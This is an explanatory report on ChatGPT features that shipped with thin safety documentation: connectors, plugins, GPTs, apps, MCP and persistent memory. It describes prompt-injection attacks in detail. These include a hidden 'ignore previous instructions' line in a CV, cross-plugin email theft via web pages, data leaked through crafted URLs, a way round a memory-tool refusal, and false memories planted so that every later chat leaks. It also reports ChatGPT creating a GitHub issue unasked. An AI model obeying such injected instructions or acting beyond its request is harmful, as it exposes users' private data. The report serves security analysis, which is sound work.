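# AI assistant features released without safety documentation: memory, connectors, third-party apps, MCP and scheduled tasks

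## Assistant features and the documents that describe their risks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are built on large language models, programs that write replies by predicting one small piece of text after another. Early versions could use only what the model had learned in training and what the user typed. Between 2023 and 2026 their developers added memory of past conversations, access to email and files, apps from other companies, and tasks that run while the user is away. They also added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an assistant use outside tools and data sources. Companies announced many of these features in a few lines of a change log. Some features came with a long description of their risks, but others had none that an ordinary user would have found.

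### Model, assistant and feature

A model is a trained network, such as o3 or GPT-5. An assistant is a product that combines a model with the developer's instructions, the tools it can call, the data it can reach and the user's settings. ChatGPT is an assistant that has run on many models. A feature is a part of the assistant other than the model, such as a connector, which links the assistant to the user's account in another service like Gmail.

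OpenAI keeps one log of changes to ChatGPT and another for its models. Even the model log includes changes made without a new model. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's personality more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

Connectors have a larger effect in a similar way. A model cannot tell someone what is on their calendar this week unless a connector fetches the entries and adds them to its input. The model itself is unchanged, but it now processes text that other people wrote, since anyone can send a calendar invitation. Safety tests done on the model alone, before the connector existed, give little idea of how it will behave with that text.

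Read access lets the assistant fetch data from another service, for example by searching a mailbox. A write action, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving a meeting, changes something outside the chat. A developer can add a user confirmation, in which the assistant shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval before acting.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is the attack that makes other people's text dangerous. David C explains it with a harmless example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

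Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to score a CV against a job's requirements. The software copies the CV into the prompt, the text the model works from, alongside the recruiter's request. The candidate has inserted a line in the CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the request and the CV as one stream of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the recruiter's request and the candidate's text. The model may score the CV on its merits, or it may approve it as the inserted line instructs, in which case the candidate has influenced a system they had no access to and the recruiter sees an ordinary favourable result.

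The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database cannot run the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to prefer the user's instructions or mark outside text as data, and both help, but the model still receives everything as a stream of tokens to continue. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises designers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit what a fooled model can do. He describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

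The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on the assistant's features. If the assistant can only read a CV, a hidden line in it can at worst win an interview for the wrong person. If the assistant can also read the recruiter's mailbox, the line could ask for salary negotiations with other candidates. The danger is then exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Sending an email is a write action, and a confirmation prompt may stop it. But an attacker can also try to get the model to open a web address with the private data added to the end, which the attacker's server then records. To the user this looks like reading a web page, so an assistant with no write actions can still leak data. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

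Training has made prompt injection harder but has not eliminated it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks on the same model succeeded 3.77% of the time when the instructions were placed in material that a tool fetched. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not measure the odds of a real breach. Even a low rate matters, though, because an attacker can email a target every day and needs only one message to work.

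### What companies publish

A release note, the shortest document a feature can come with, is a dated entry on what has changed and who gets it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list a new way to pay in Vietnam and an always-on agent with its own cloud computer in entries dated within a month of each other.

Help pages explain how to switch on a feature and use it, and they can also include warnings. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* described settings that let users choose when the assistant must ask permission. OpenAI warned that the most permissive setting "carries elevated risk" because actions may run without another confirmation. The warning describes the risk and its source but does not indicate how large the risk is.

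Companies also publish safety posts, each about one danger or defence. In a post on links, OpenAI described safeguards against an agent leaking a user's data through a web address and listed what they do not guarantee, including that a page is free of harmful instructions. OpenAI also shipped a security update for its browser, Atlas, after its own automated attacks found a new class of prompt injection. In a post that followed, it called prompt injection "a long-term AI security challenge".

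Business customers get separate papers, written for the security staff who must approve a product. Vendors usually offer these through a trust center, a web portal of certificates, audit reports and data-handling policies. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) covers login flows, encryption and administrator settings in detail. It also warns administrators who add their own MCP tools about prompt injection, mistaken write actions that destroy data, and malicious servers. The file is on a public server, though its footer reads "Confidential & proprietary", and few people connecting a personal Gmail account will open it.

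The system card, a developer's report on safety tests, results and safeguards, is the most complete of these documents. OpenAI collects its cards on its *Deployment safety* site, where the latest updates in late 2026 were all for models and model variants. Some cards do cover products, though. The card for deep research, a ChatGPT mode that browses the web in many steps and writes a report with citations, is a good example of what a risk document can contain.

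OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how prompt injection from a malicious web page might make the model give a wrong answer or reveal private information, such as an API key (a password for software) that the user had pasted into the conversation. OpenAI trained the model on new examples of such attacks and, separately, barred deep research from building arbitrary web addresses, so that even a fooled model could not put the key into one. It tested five kinds of attack, in text and in images. Before the safeguards, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time and image attacks between 5% and 19%. Afterwards, eight of the ten rates were zero, and the other two each reflected a single success. OpenAI acknowledged that real attacks would probably be more advanced than the test set, which left "some residual risk".

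This much detail lets readers question the testing in ways a release note would not. The image tests after the safeguards had fewer than 40 attempts each, and an attack that works 8% of the time would still fail in all of 35 attempts about once in twenty. All five attacks tried to change the model's answer, making it print "hacked" or recommend a website. None tried to steal data, so OpenAI was relying on the ban on arbitrary addresses to prevent the second harm.

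### Two release notes from June 2025

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that spends longer on each answer. OpenAI's log entry for the release includes benchmark charts and a list of limitations. For "full safety details", OpenAI refers readers to the o3 system card, explaining that o3 and o3-pro use the same underlying model.

Six days earlier, the company had announced connectors for deep research to eleven services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and Teams. The same day, it let administrators and some individual users build custom connectors through MCP. The connectors entry ends with a link to more information, and the MCP entry ends with a link on how to build a connector. OpenAI mentions no risk in either entry.

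OpenAI seems to cite safety results for models rather than for features. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI linked to its Safety Evaluations Hub, and when it made GPT-5 warmer in August, it reported that the change had not increased flattery on the tests in the system card. It cited no such measurements when it gave ChatGPT access to mailboxes.

The reason may be the one in the o3-pro entry, that the old card still applies if the model is the same. Deep research already had a card, but OpenAI wrote it in February, when the outsider's text came from the web and the private data was whatever the user had typed or uploaded. From 4 June, the private data could be years of correspondence, and the outsider's text could arrive in the same mailbox.

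A release that links to a system card may still leave a feature's risks undocumented. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists browsing, file search, memory and automations among the tools these models can use. Its safety evaluations test for harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements and bias, and whether the model puts the developer's instructions above the user's, for instance when a pupil tries to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answer. None of them tests whether the model follows instructions hidden in a file or web page. The o3-pro link therefore led to a serious document with little about hidden instructions, the risk that matters most for connectors.

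OpenAI gave more warnings in June 2025 than the two entries suggest. JikGuard's *ChatGPT now supports MCP for business data access, but safety risks remain* (18 June 2025) reports that OpenAI advised users to avoid third-party MCP servers unless the official provider of the service hosted them. ITdaily's trade report on the launch, *ChatGPT gets new connectors for Google Drive, Dropbox, and SharePoint*, reports that OpenAI does not verify custom connectors. These warnings appeared in guidance that people read once they had decided to build or connect something.

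### Deciding whether a feature came without safety documentation

The fairest way to judge a release is to look at what the public could read on launch day and, separately, at what the company published later. Safety documentation here means any published text that describes a feature's risks and how the company tested or reduced them, or which ones it left open. A warning on a help page partly meets this definition. An older card for the same product counts only for the risks it describes.

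Safety documentation matters at launch because that is when people start deciding whether to connect their accounts. By this measure, connectors fall somewhere in the middle. When they launched on 4 June 2025, a card on prompt injection in deep research already existed, but it predated connectors and the release note did not mention it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave a fuller account six weeks later, on 17 July, for a related product, an agent that could use connectors and also act on websites. The card named a connector as a place from which an injection might steal data, and it reported test results. With the visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the data first. Operator with o3, an earlier OpenAI agent, resisted 75% on the second test. These figures are for the model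 alone, without the monitors and confirmation prompts around it, and they are much more useful to a worried user than a list of supported services.

The test's largest blind spot is internal work, because a company may review a feature carefully and publish nothing. Sometimes a feature's design suggests that such a review took place. In *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, the security blog Embrace The Red noted that OpenAI required custom connectors to follow a set pattern of search and fetch tools, which kept the agent away from tools that change or delete data. The blog inferred that the company had thought about the threat. That is probably right, but outsiders still have no way to know which threats OpenAI considered or which risks it decided to accept.

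Web pages also change. The help page for connectors now describes "connected apps", found under a menu named Plugins, and its current warnings may be much newer than the feature. OpenAI added a section to the o3 card in April 2026, a year after the model's release. The card's web version is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before o3 launched. Old copies, where they survive, can show whether a page has changed. Devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025) preserves the connectors entry in the same words as OpenAI's current log, so in that case the comparison uses the original text.

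A document that nobody can find today may still have existed. The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, therefore keeps an archived copy beside each link. Where a search has found nothing, as in part of the entry on *ChatGPT Agent*, its compilers write "None found".

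## Third-party integrations in ChatGPT, from plugins to the plugin directory

Plugins were the first feature that let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, it warned the public that testers had managed to misuse them, for example by sending spam. It later replaced plugins with custom GPTs, then added apps, and in July 2026 it brought back the word "plugin" for a package that can hold both apps and written instructions. Over those three years OpenAI kept lengthening its rules for developers but stopped mentioning attacks in its announcements to users.

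### How an integration works

All of these integrations work in much the same way. The developer runs an online service and writes a description of what it can do. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, uses a to-do list as its example. Its description is a short file called a manifest, which contains a name, a contact address and a link to the list of requests the service accepts. When a user switches the plugin on, ChatGPT adds the description to the text the model works from. If the user then asks what they have to do today, the model can write a request to the to-do service. ChatGPT sends the request, the service sends back the list, and the list becomes part of the conversation. The model then uses it to write a reply. Newer apps do the same through MCP, where each action a service offers is called a "tool".

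The user sees little of this. The manifest in OpenAI's example describes the plugin twice, once for people and once for the model, and the format does not require the two descriptions to agree.

A dishonest developer could word the tool description that the model reads so that the model picks their tool when the user wanted a rival's. They could ask for more data than the job needs, such as by giving a weather tool a field for "background on the user", which the model would fill in from the conversation and send to the developer's server. They could also hide instructions in the tool's reply, as the candidate did in the CV, without having to wait for someone to open a document.

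An honest developer can pass on an attack without knowing it. A tool that fetches web pages or video transcripts returns whatever strangers wrote in them. Someone could also break into the developer's server and change what the tool returns, months after anyone checked it. OpenAI can see the requests and replies that pass through ChatGPT, but not what happens to the data on the developer's machines.

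### What OpenAI disclosed in March 2023

OpenAI first gave plugin access to a small group of paying subscribers and developers from a waitlist. Twelve companies had built the first plugins, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, a service that passes data between other companies' apps.

Before the launch, OpenAI and outside partners red-teamed plugins, attacking them to find weaknesses. OpenAI reported that plugins released without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse the information sent to them. It also warned that plugins could help fraudsters, and that the model's mistakes might do more damage once it could act in new areas.

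OpenAI gave the most detail about safeguards for the tools it had made itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so the model could not use it to buy or post anything. OpenAI acknowledged that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Opening a web address is enough to leak data. The code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, had no internet access. A third tool searched a person's or a company's own documents. OpenAI said that it had no external effects and that its main risk was exposing files to people who should not see them. That is true of the tool on its own, but some of those documents could be emails from strangers, and another plugin in the same chat could act on instructions hidden in them.

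OpenAI was vaguer about plugins from other companies. It said it was using the red team's findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users when a plugin was running, and decide how fast to expand access. It did not list the behaviours it had restricted or say how often the testers' attacks succeeded.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which has a short section on connecting the model to other systems. One red-teamer gave GPT-4 tools for searching chemistry papers, looking up molecules, proposing variations on them and checking whether a supplier sold the result. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found similar compounds for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package reached the tester's home, and OpenAI could not tell why. OpenAI argued that developers should test powerful models in the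 settings where people will use them, together with the surrounding tools and organisations. The example concerns a user who might misuse honest tools. In the plugins post, OpenAI also warned the public that the tools could endanger the user.

Some readers thought the warning was far too mild. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a commentary on the launch, said that Zapier connects the model to all your private accounts, and mocked OpenAI's paragraph on risk for stating the obvious. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who had been on the GPT-4 red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that the model could become very powerful with internet access. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had tested plug-ins before launch.

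### Attacks during the plugins beta

The plugins beta began on 12 May 2023. On 15 May, Willison (2023) described in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* the first indirect prompt injection attack he had seen outside a test. Someone had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, and when a user asked the VoxScript plugin to summarise the video, the model received those instructions.

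Most of the early examples were harmless, such as one that made Bing Chat talk like a pirate. Then Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed how to steal email. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the attack. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with the WebPilot plugin, and the page contains hidden instructions. Following them, the model uses the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail. It summarises the email in 20 words, encodes the summary, adds it to the end of a web address and has WebPilot open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker.

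Both plugins worked as designed. Someone reviewing them separately would have found a page reader (WebPilot) and an email tool that the user had chosen to connect (Zapier). In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger explained the fix that followed and named the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another.

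OpenAI's best-documented response was to an accident. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub without being asked, while the Link Reader and Chat With Code plugins were switched on. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat With Code for breaking its policy that plugins must ask for the user's confirmation. Rehberger, who had already written about a way to attack the plugin, warned that others were still vulnerable. The policy was sensible, but OpenAI had let a plugin that broke it into the store.

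The March announcement anticipated these cases fairly well, since the red team had listed both prompt injection and the misuse of private information. It was weaker on combinations of plugins. OpenAI had described what a single plugin might do, but the email theft required two.

### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, which would later replace plugins. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for one purpose, with its own instructions, uploaded files and choice of tools. OpenAI invited anyone to build one without writing code (*Introducing GPTs*, 2023). Builders could also add "actions", which link a GPT to outside services as plugins had, and developers could reuse a plugin's manifest to create an action. OpenAI's examples included connecting a user's inbox.

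The post's section on privacy and safety mostly covers content risks. OpenAI had set up systems to check GPTs against its usage policies and keep out fraud, hateful material and adult themes. Builders could verify their identity, and users could report a GPT. OpenAI did not mention prompt injection or any red-team findings, even though actions brought back the main risk of plugins and the attacks of that spring were public. It said it was thinking about the societal implications of agents and would share more analysis soon. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* was more specific and predicted personalised phishing and privacy violations once agents could act for people.

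OpenAI also promised that builders would not see users' chats. That promise covers the chat log, but a builder can write an action that calls the builder's own server, which receives whatever the model puts in the request. Users can choose whether a GPT may send data to an outside service. On its current help page, *GPTs in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store the data, and it tells people to use only GPTs whose services they trust.

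The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. By then users had made more than 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Many were for private use, but the total was still far larger than the twelve partners OpenAI had chosen at first. To publish in the store, builders had to verify a name or website, and OpenAI used automated checks and human reviewers. It did not report how many GPTs the reviewers rejected, or whether they examined the outside services that GPTs called.

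### Apps and the renaming of connectors

On 6 October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps, which can show a map or a playlist inside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) names seven launch partners, including Spotify and the property site Zillow. The Apps SDK is an MCP-based toolkit for developers to build their own apps. ChatGPT could now also suggest an app the user had not mentioned, so someone discussing buying a home might see Zillow's listings.

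The safety section of the announcement is three short paragraphs long and mentions no attacks or tests. Apps must follow OpenAI's usage policies and suit all audiences, and developers must have a clear privacy policy and collect as little data as they can. ChatGPT asks the user before it connects an app for the first time. OpenAI also published draft rules for developers and warned in *Build with the Apps SDK* that they might change.

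A month later, OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which explains the attack and connects it to assistants that can reach a user's data in other apps. Anyone who read both posts could work out that the new apps were exposed to it. But the post covers AI tools in general, and OpenAI did not present it as a description of the risks of apps.

OpenAI began accepting apps from other developers on 17 December. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) promised that users connecting an app would see what types of data might go to the developer, along with the developer's privacy policy. Users could disconnect an app at any time. In October, OpenAI had also promised to add controls later that year over which categories of data each app could use, but the December post does not mention them.

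OpenAI then announced the app directory in its release notes of 18 December. In the same entry, it said that connectors would now appear there as apps and that it had changed the wording across its help pages. This made the menus simpler, but "app" now covered both a map of houses for sale and access to somebody's mailbox. People looking for the risks of the Gmail app may also not think to search for "connectors", the word used in most of the 2025 documents.

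### The plugin directory

On 9 July 2026 the plugin directory replaced the app directory. OpenAI covered the change in a short paragraph of the release notes, saying that existing app connections would continue as before and mentioning no risks. A plugin can now include apps, templates for administrators, and "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. Some plugins connect several apps at once. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

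In late September, plugins gained interactive panels and forms within ChatGPT. Three months earlier, OpenAI had warned in its white paper for business customers that a custom app could show a misleading panel that encourages people to do something unsafe. That warning concerned apps OpenAI does not vet, and OpenAI does review plugins for the public directory. Still, the September release note has no similar warning for ordinary users.

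The fullest account of what might go wrong is now in the rules for developers. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Plugins* requires a tool's description to match what the tool does. It forbids descriptions that persuade the model to prefer the tool over a rival's, or to call it more often than the user's request justifies. Developers may not ask for the whole conversation "just in case", try to reconstruct it, or collect passwords, payment card data or protected health information. These rules cover most of the ways a dishonest developer could interfere.

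Developers must also label each tool to show whether it changes anything and whether the change is destructive. Wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. The labels matter because ChatGPT can use them to decide when to ask for approval. Developers must count any tool that posts a message, sends an email or uploads a file as a write action, a rule that OpenAI describes as a way to reduce leaks. But read-only tools can also reveal private information to the developer, for example when the model searches for clinics that treat a particular illness.

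On a separate page, *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI tells developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to require human confirmation before any irreversible action. This warning is at least as blunt as the one from March 2023, but OpenAI wrote it for people who build plugins, and people who install them are unlikely to see it.

Developers can now learn much more about the risks than they could in 2023, but people who read only the announcements learn less. OpenAI did not mention prompt injection or report any tests in its announcements of GPTs, the GPT Store, apps or either directory. It published results for hidden instructions in the ChatGPT agent card of July 2025, but that card covered OpenAI's own agent and came out before outside developers could submit apps. The four findings from March 2023 are still the most specific that OpenAI has included in a launch announcement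 for third-party integrations, and they had no numbers.

### Whether review protects users better than a report

Reviewing each app arguably does more for users than publishing a report. Few people read system cards, and a directory changes too often for one document to describe it. When OpenAI removed Chat With Code, it protected everyone who had installed the plugin, including people who had never read about prompt injection. A user who had read the March warning could have done little except avoid plugins.

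The current review is also fairly demanding. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must verify their identity. For a plugin that uses MCP, they must also provide a video of it working, five cases in which it should act, three in which it should not, and a working test account if users have to sign in. Automated checks look for problems in the descriptions and tools. After publication, OpenAI scans the developer's server every day. If a scan flags a changed tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. This makes it harder for a developer to get a harmless description approved and then replace it with a harmful one.

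The review has gaps, though. Developers write the test cases themselves, so they mainly show that the plugin does its job. The daily scans compare tool descriptions, so they can miss a server that starts returning hostile text while its description stays the same. Changes that pass the automated checks can go live without a new submission. The email theft of 2023 would also be hard to catch by reviewing plugins one at a time, since neither plugin was at fault.

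Users may also take approval to mean more than it does. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI says means it has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. That description does not mention security, and OpenAI tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security checks.

The published rules can also differ from what is in the directory. The August 2026 rules ban plugins from carrying out money transfers, crypto transfers or investment trades. Yet OpenAI's help page for plugins, updated that autumn, includes instructions for what to do when a trade made through the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is still pending. OpenAI may have changed the rule or made an exception for a partner, but a user comparing the two pages could not tell which.

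Review probably protects most users better than a report they would never open. However, OpenAI's guide to the review process has no figures on how many plugins OpenAI rejects or how many planted attacks its reviewers and scanners catch. Without these figures, users and outside researchers have to take the quality of the review on trust. OpenAI could publish them without revealing much to attackers.

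### The retirement of GPTs

On 11 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs and help people move them to plugins. Users with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, but some customers have until 11 February 2027, including those in workspaces that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

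Users have to open a GPT or mention it by name, whereas ChatGPT can use an installed plugin on its own. GPTs also do not use saved memories or earlier conversations, but plugins work in ordinary chats, where ChatGPT may draw on both. After the move from GPTs to plugins, a stranger's instructions could therefore run in a conversation that already contains a good deal of information about the user. In its release note, OpenAI advises people to test their migrated plugins and check who can use them, but it does not mention memory.

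## Persistent memory

Persistent memory is information that an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. When ChatGPT's memory is on, the software gives the model notes about the user before the first message of each chat, in addition to the standing instructions that its developer and user have written. This saves people from repeating themselves, but anything that gets into the notes, whether a mistake, a medical detail or a stranger's instruction, can affect unrelated chats.

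OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory about a dozen times since early 2024. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and its launch post. Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals.

| Date | Change | Who got it, and the default |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Test of saved memories | A small share of free and Plus users |
| 29 April 2024 | Saved memories | Plus users outside Europe and Korea; on by default |
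| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 10 April 2025 | References to past chats | Plus and Pro users; on for those already using memory |
| 8 May 2025 | References to past chats in Europe | Plus and Pro users; off by default |
| 3 June 2025 | A lighter version of the same | Free users; on outside Europe for those already using memory |
| 22 August 2025 | Project-only memory | Optional for each new project |
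| 15 October 2025 | Automatic ranking of saved memories | Plus and Pro users, who can switch it off |
| 15 January 2026 | Better search for details in past chats | Plus and Pro users |
| 5 May 2026 | Saved files and connected Gmail as context | Plus and Pro users, where available |
| 4 June 2026 | Automatically updated memory | Plus and Pro users in the US first; they can go back to the old system |
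| 13 August 2026 | Computer History | Pro, Business and Enterprise users on macOS; off by default |

### Saved memories

The original feature works like a notepad. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

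*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) explained the mechanism a day after the announcement. OpenAI had added a tool called "bio" to the system prompt. When the user asks the model to remember something, or the model picks out a detail itself, the model sends a short text to that tool. The software saves the text and adds it to the system prompt of every later chat, in a section that Rehberger found was headed "Model Set Context". The model receives these notes along with its other instructions and can act on any of them.

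Users could read their saved memories, delete individual ones or switch memory off. Deleting a chat did not delete the memories that came from it. After the early test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that appeared whenever the model saved something.

OpenAI's launch post has two sentences on safety. OpenAI wrote there that memory raised new questions about what to remember and how to use it. The company said it was taking steps to reduce bias and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The post includes no test results and no mention of prompt injection, although Rehberger had shown nine months earlier that hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT leak a user's email.

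### References to past chats

OpenAI made a much bigger change on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's earlier conversations, but it published very little about it. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) wrote that the closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a post on Twitter. OpenAI also added a short update to the top of its 14-month-old launch post. Its release notes did not mention the change until 8 May, when the feature reached Europe.

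OpenAI did not explain how the feature worked, so outsiders investigated. After reading Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), Willison concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's conversations, updated it often, and put it into the system prompt of each new chat. He had previously guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats as needed.

He first noticed the effect when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could guess where a photo was taken, because the model already had information about where he lived.

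Willison then got ChatGPT to print the summary. It covered his technical interests over ten months, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans and the tone he liked in replies. It also held information he had never typed into a chat, including his type of phone, the age of his account, the average length of his messages and the share of his chats that used each model. Of his last 121 messages, 30 were listed as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

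This evidence comes from asking a model to repeat its own instructions, and models sometimes make things up. That seems unlikely here because the text matched Willison's history in many small details. He thought ChatGPT had selected the details well, but he disliked losing control over them. He could read the old notes one by one and delete any that got in the way, but the new summary had no list of individual notes. He could still switch the feature off or archive a chat to keep it out of the summary.

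Four months later OpenAI introduced project-only memory, which lets a group of chats share context with each other but not with the user's other chats. Willison said it was exactly what he had asked for. But users have to choose it, and general memory stays on elsewhere.

### Automatically updated memory

On 5 May 2026 ChatGPT began to personalise answers using saved files and a connected Gmail account, as well as past chats. On 4 June OpenAI replaced the list of saved memories with a system it calls "dreaming", starting with paying users in the United States.

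OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes all three versions. Saved memories depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and they went out of date. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI now describes as the first form of dreaming, added a background process that read past chats and wrote notes without being asked. The 2026 version uses the same kind of process without relying on a list of saved notes. After the July trip, it can change "you're going to Singapore" to "you went to Singapore". Users can read and correct a summary of what it has collected. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the system.

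OpenAI compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions on three abilities and reported improvements. The first was whether ChatGPT recalled facts about the user, such as which underwater camera they owned. The second was whether it respected preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third was whether it noticed that time had passed and stopped recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who had gone home.

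All three tests measure usefulness, and they assume that everything in memory came from the user. OpenAI could have used the same method to test for attacks by placing a hostile document in an old chat, letting the background process run, and counting how often the document's instructions reached the summary or changed a later answer. The post doesn't describe any such test, or any test of whether the system collects health details that the 2024 version was supposed to avoid.

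On the same day, OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to all logged-in users. This optional setting limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection. OpenAI's examples of what it restricts do not include memory. In that day's release notes, OpenAI warned about prompt injection in connection with the web but did not mention it when describing the new memory system.

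### Planted memories

In May 2024, weeks after memory reached Plus users, Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's memory, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. When he referred in a chat to a Google document containing instructions, ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a memory. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder, because the model at first refused to use the memory tool after reading one. Rehberger got past this by combining the request with another task or delaying it until a later message, though neither worked every time.

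He could plant dozens of false memories at once, and a similar attack could delete all the real ones. The main sign for the user was the "Memory updated" notice. The false memories appeared in new chats, long after the user had closed the document.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. The distinction has some logic, because security teams usually repair faulty code, and there may be none to repair when a model obeys a sentence in a document. But the fixes Rehberger suggested were ordinary software rules that don't require the model to recognise an attack. ChatGPT could ask the user before saving any memory once outside text had entered the chat, always ask before deleting all memories, and limit how many it saved at a time.

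In June he sent OpenAI a stronger demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user opens a hostile website or document in ChatGPT's Mac app, hidden text in it plants a memory. In every later chat, the model follows that memory and adds an invisible image to its replies. The image's address contains the text of the conversation, which reaches the attacker's server when the app tries to load the image. The user sees nothing unusual, and the leak continues until someone deletes the memory or blocks the images.

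Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023, and in December of that year OpenAI added a check on image addresses to the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the user's app rather than on OpenAI's servers, so each new app needed its own. The iPhone app did not have it, and neither did the Mac and Android apps when they came out in 2024. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after the June report.

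TechSpot accurately called this a partial fix. It stopped the Mac app from sending conversations to attackers through images, but attackers could still use websites and documents to plant false memories that would shape the assistant's answers, such as a fake phone number for the user's bank.

Memory makes prompt injection worse mainly by extending a successful attack from one chat to every later chat, including those in which the user opens nothing suspicious. As an illustration, if a model resists 98% of planted instructions and the user opens one hostile document a week, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a year is about 65%.

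Google's Gemini had the same weakness. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger got past Google's defences against prompt injection and altered what the assistant remembered. Rehberger also got past the protections OpenAI had added by then.

Later research examined how attackers could steal memories as well as corrupt them. In late 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described weaknesses in ChatGPT that increased the damage an indirect prompt injection could do. OpenText Cybersecurity's *Researchers find ChatGPT vulnerabilities that let attackers trick AI into leaking data* reports that there were seven, affecting GPT-4o and GPT-5, and that attackers could use them to take personal information from users' memories and chat histories. OpenAI had fixed some of them by the time Tenable published.

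In January 2026 the security company Radware disclosed an attack it named ZombieAgent. According to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, Radware's researchers bypassed ChatGPT's protections, took user data and planted lasting instructions in its memory. The attack needed no click from the user. Nelson's *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection* reports Radware's argument that connectors and memory make each other more dangerous, because connectors let in text written by strangers and memory keeps the instructions hidden in it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

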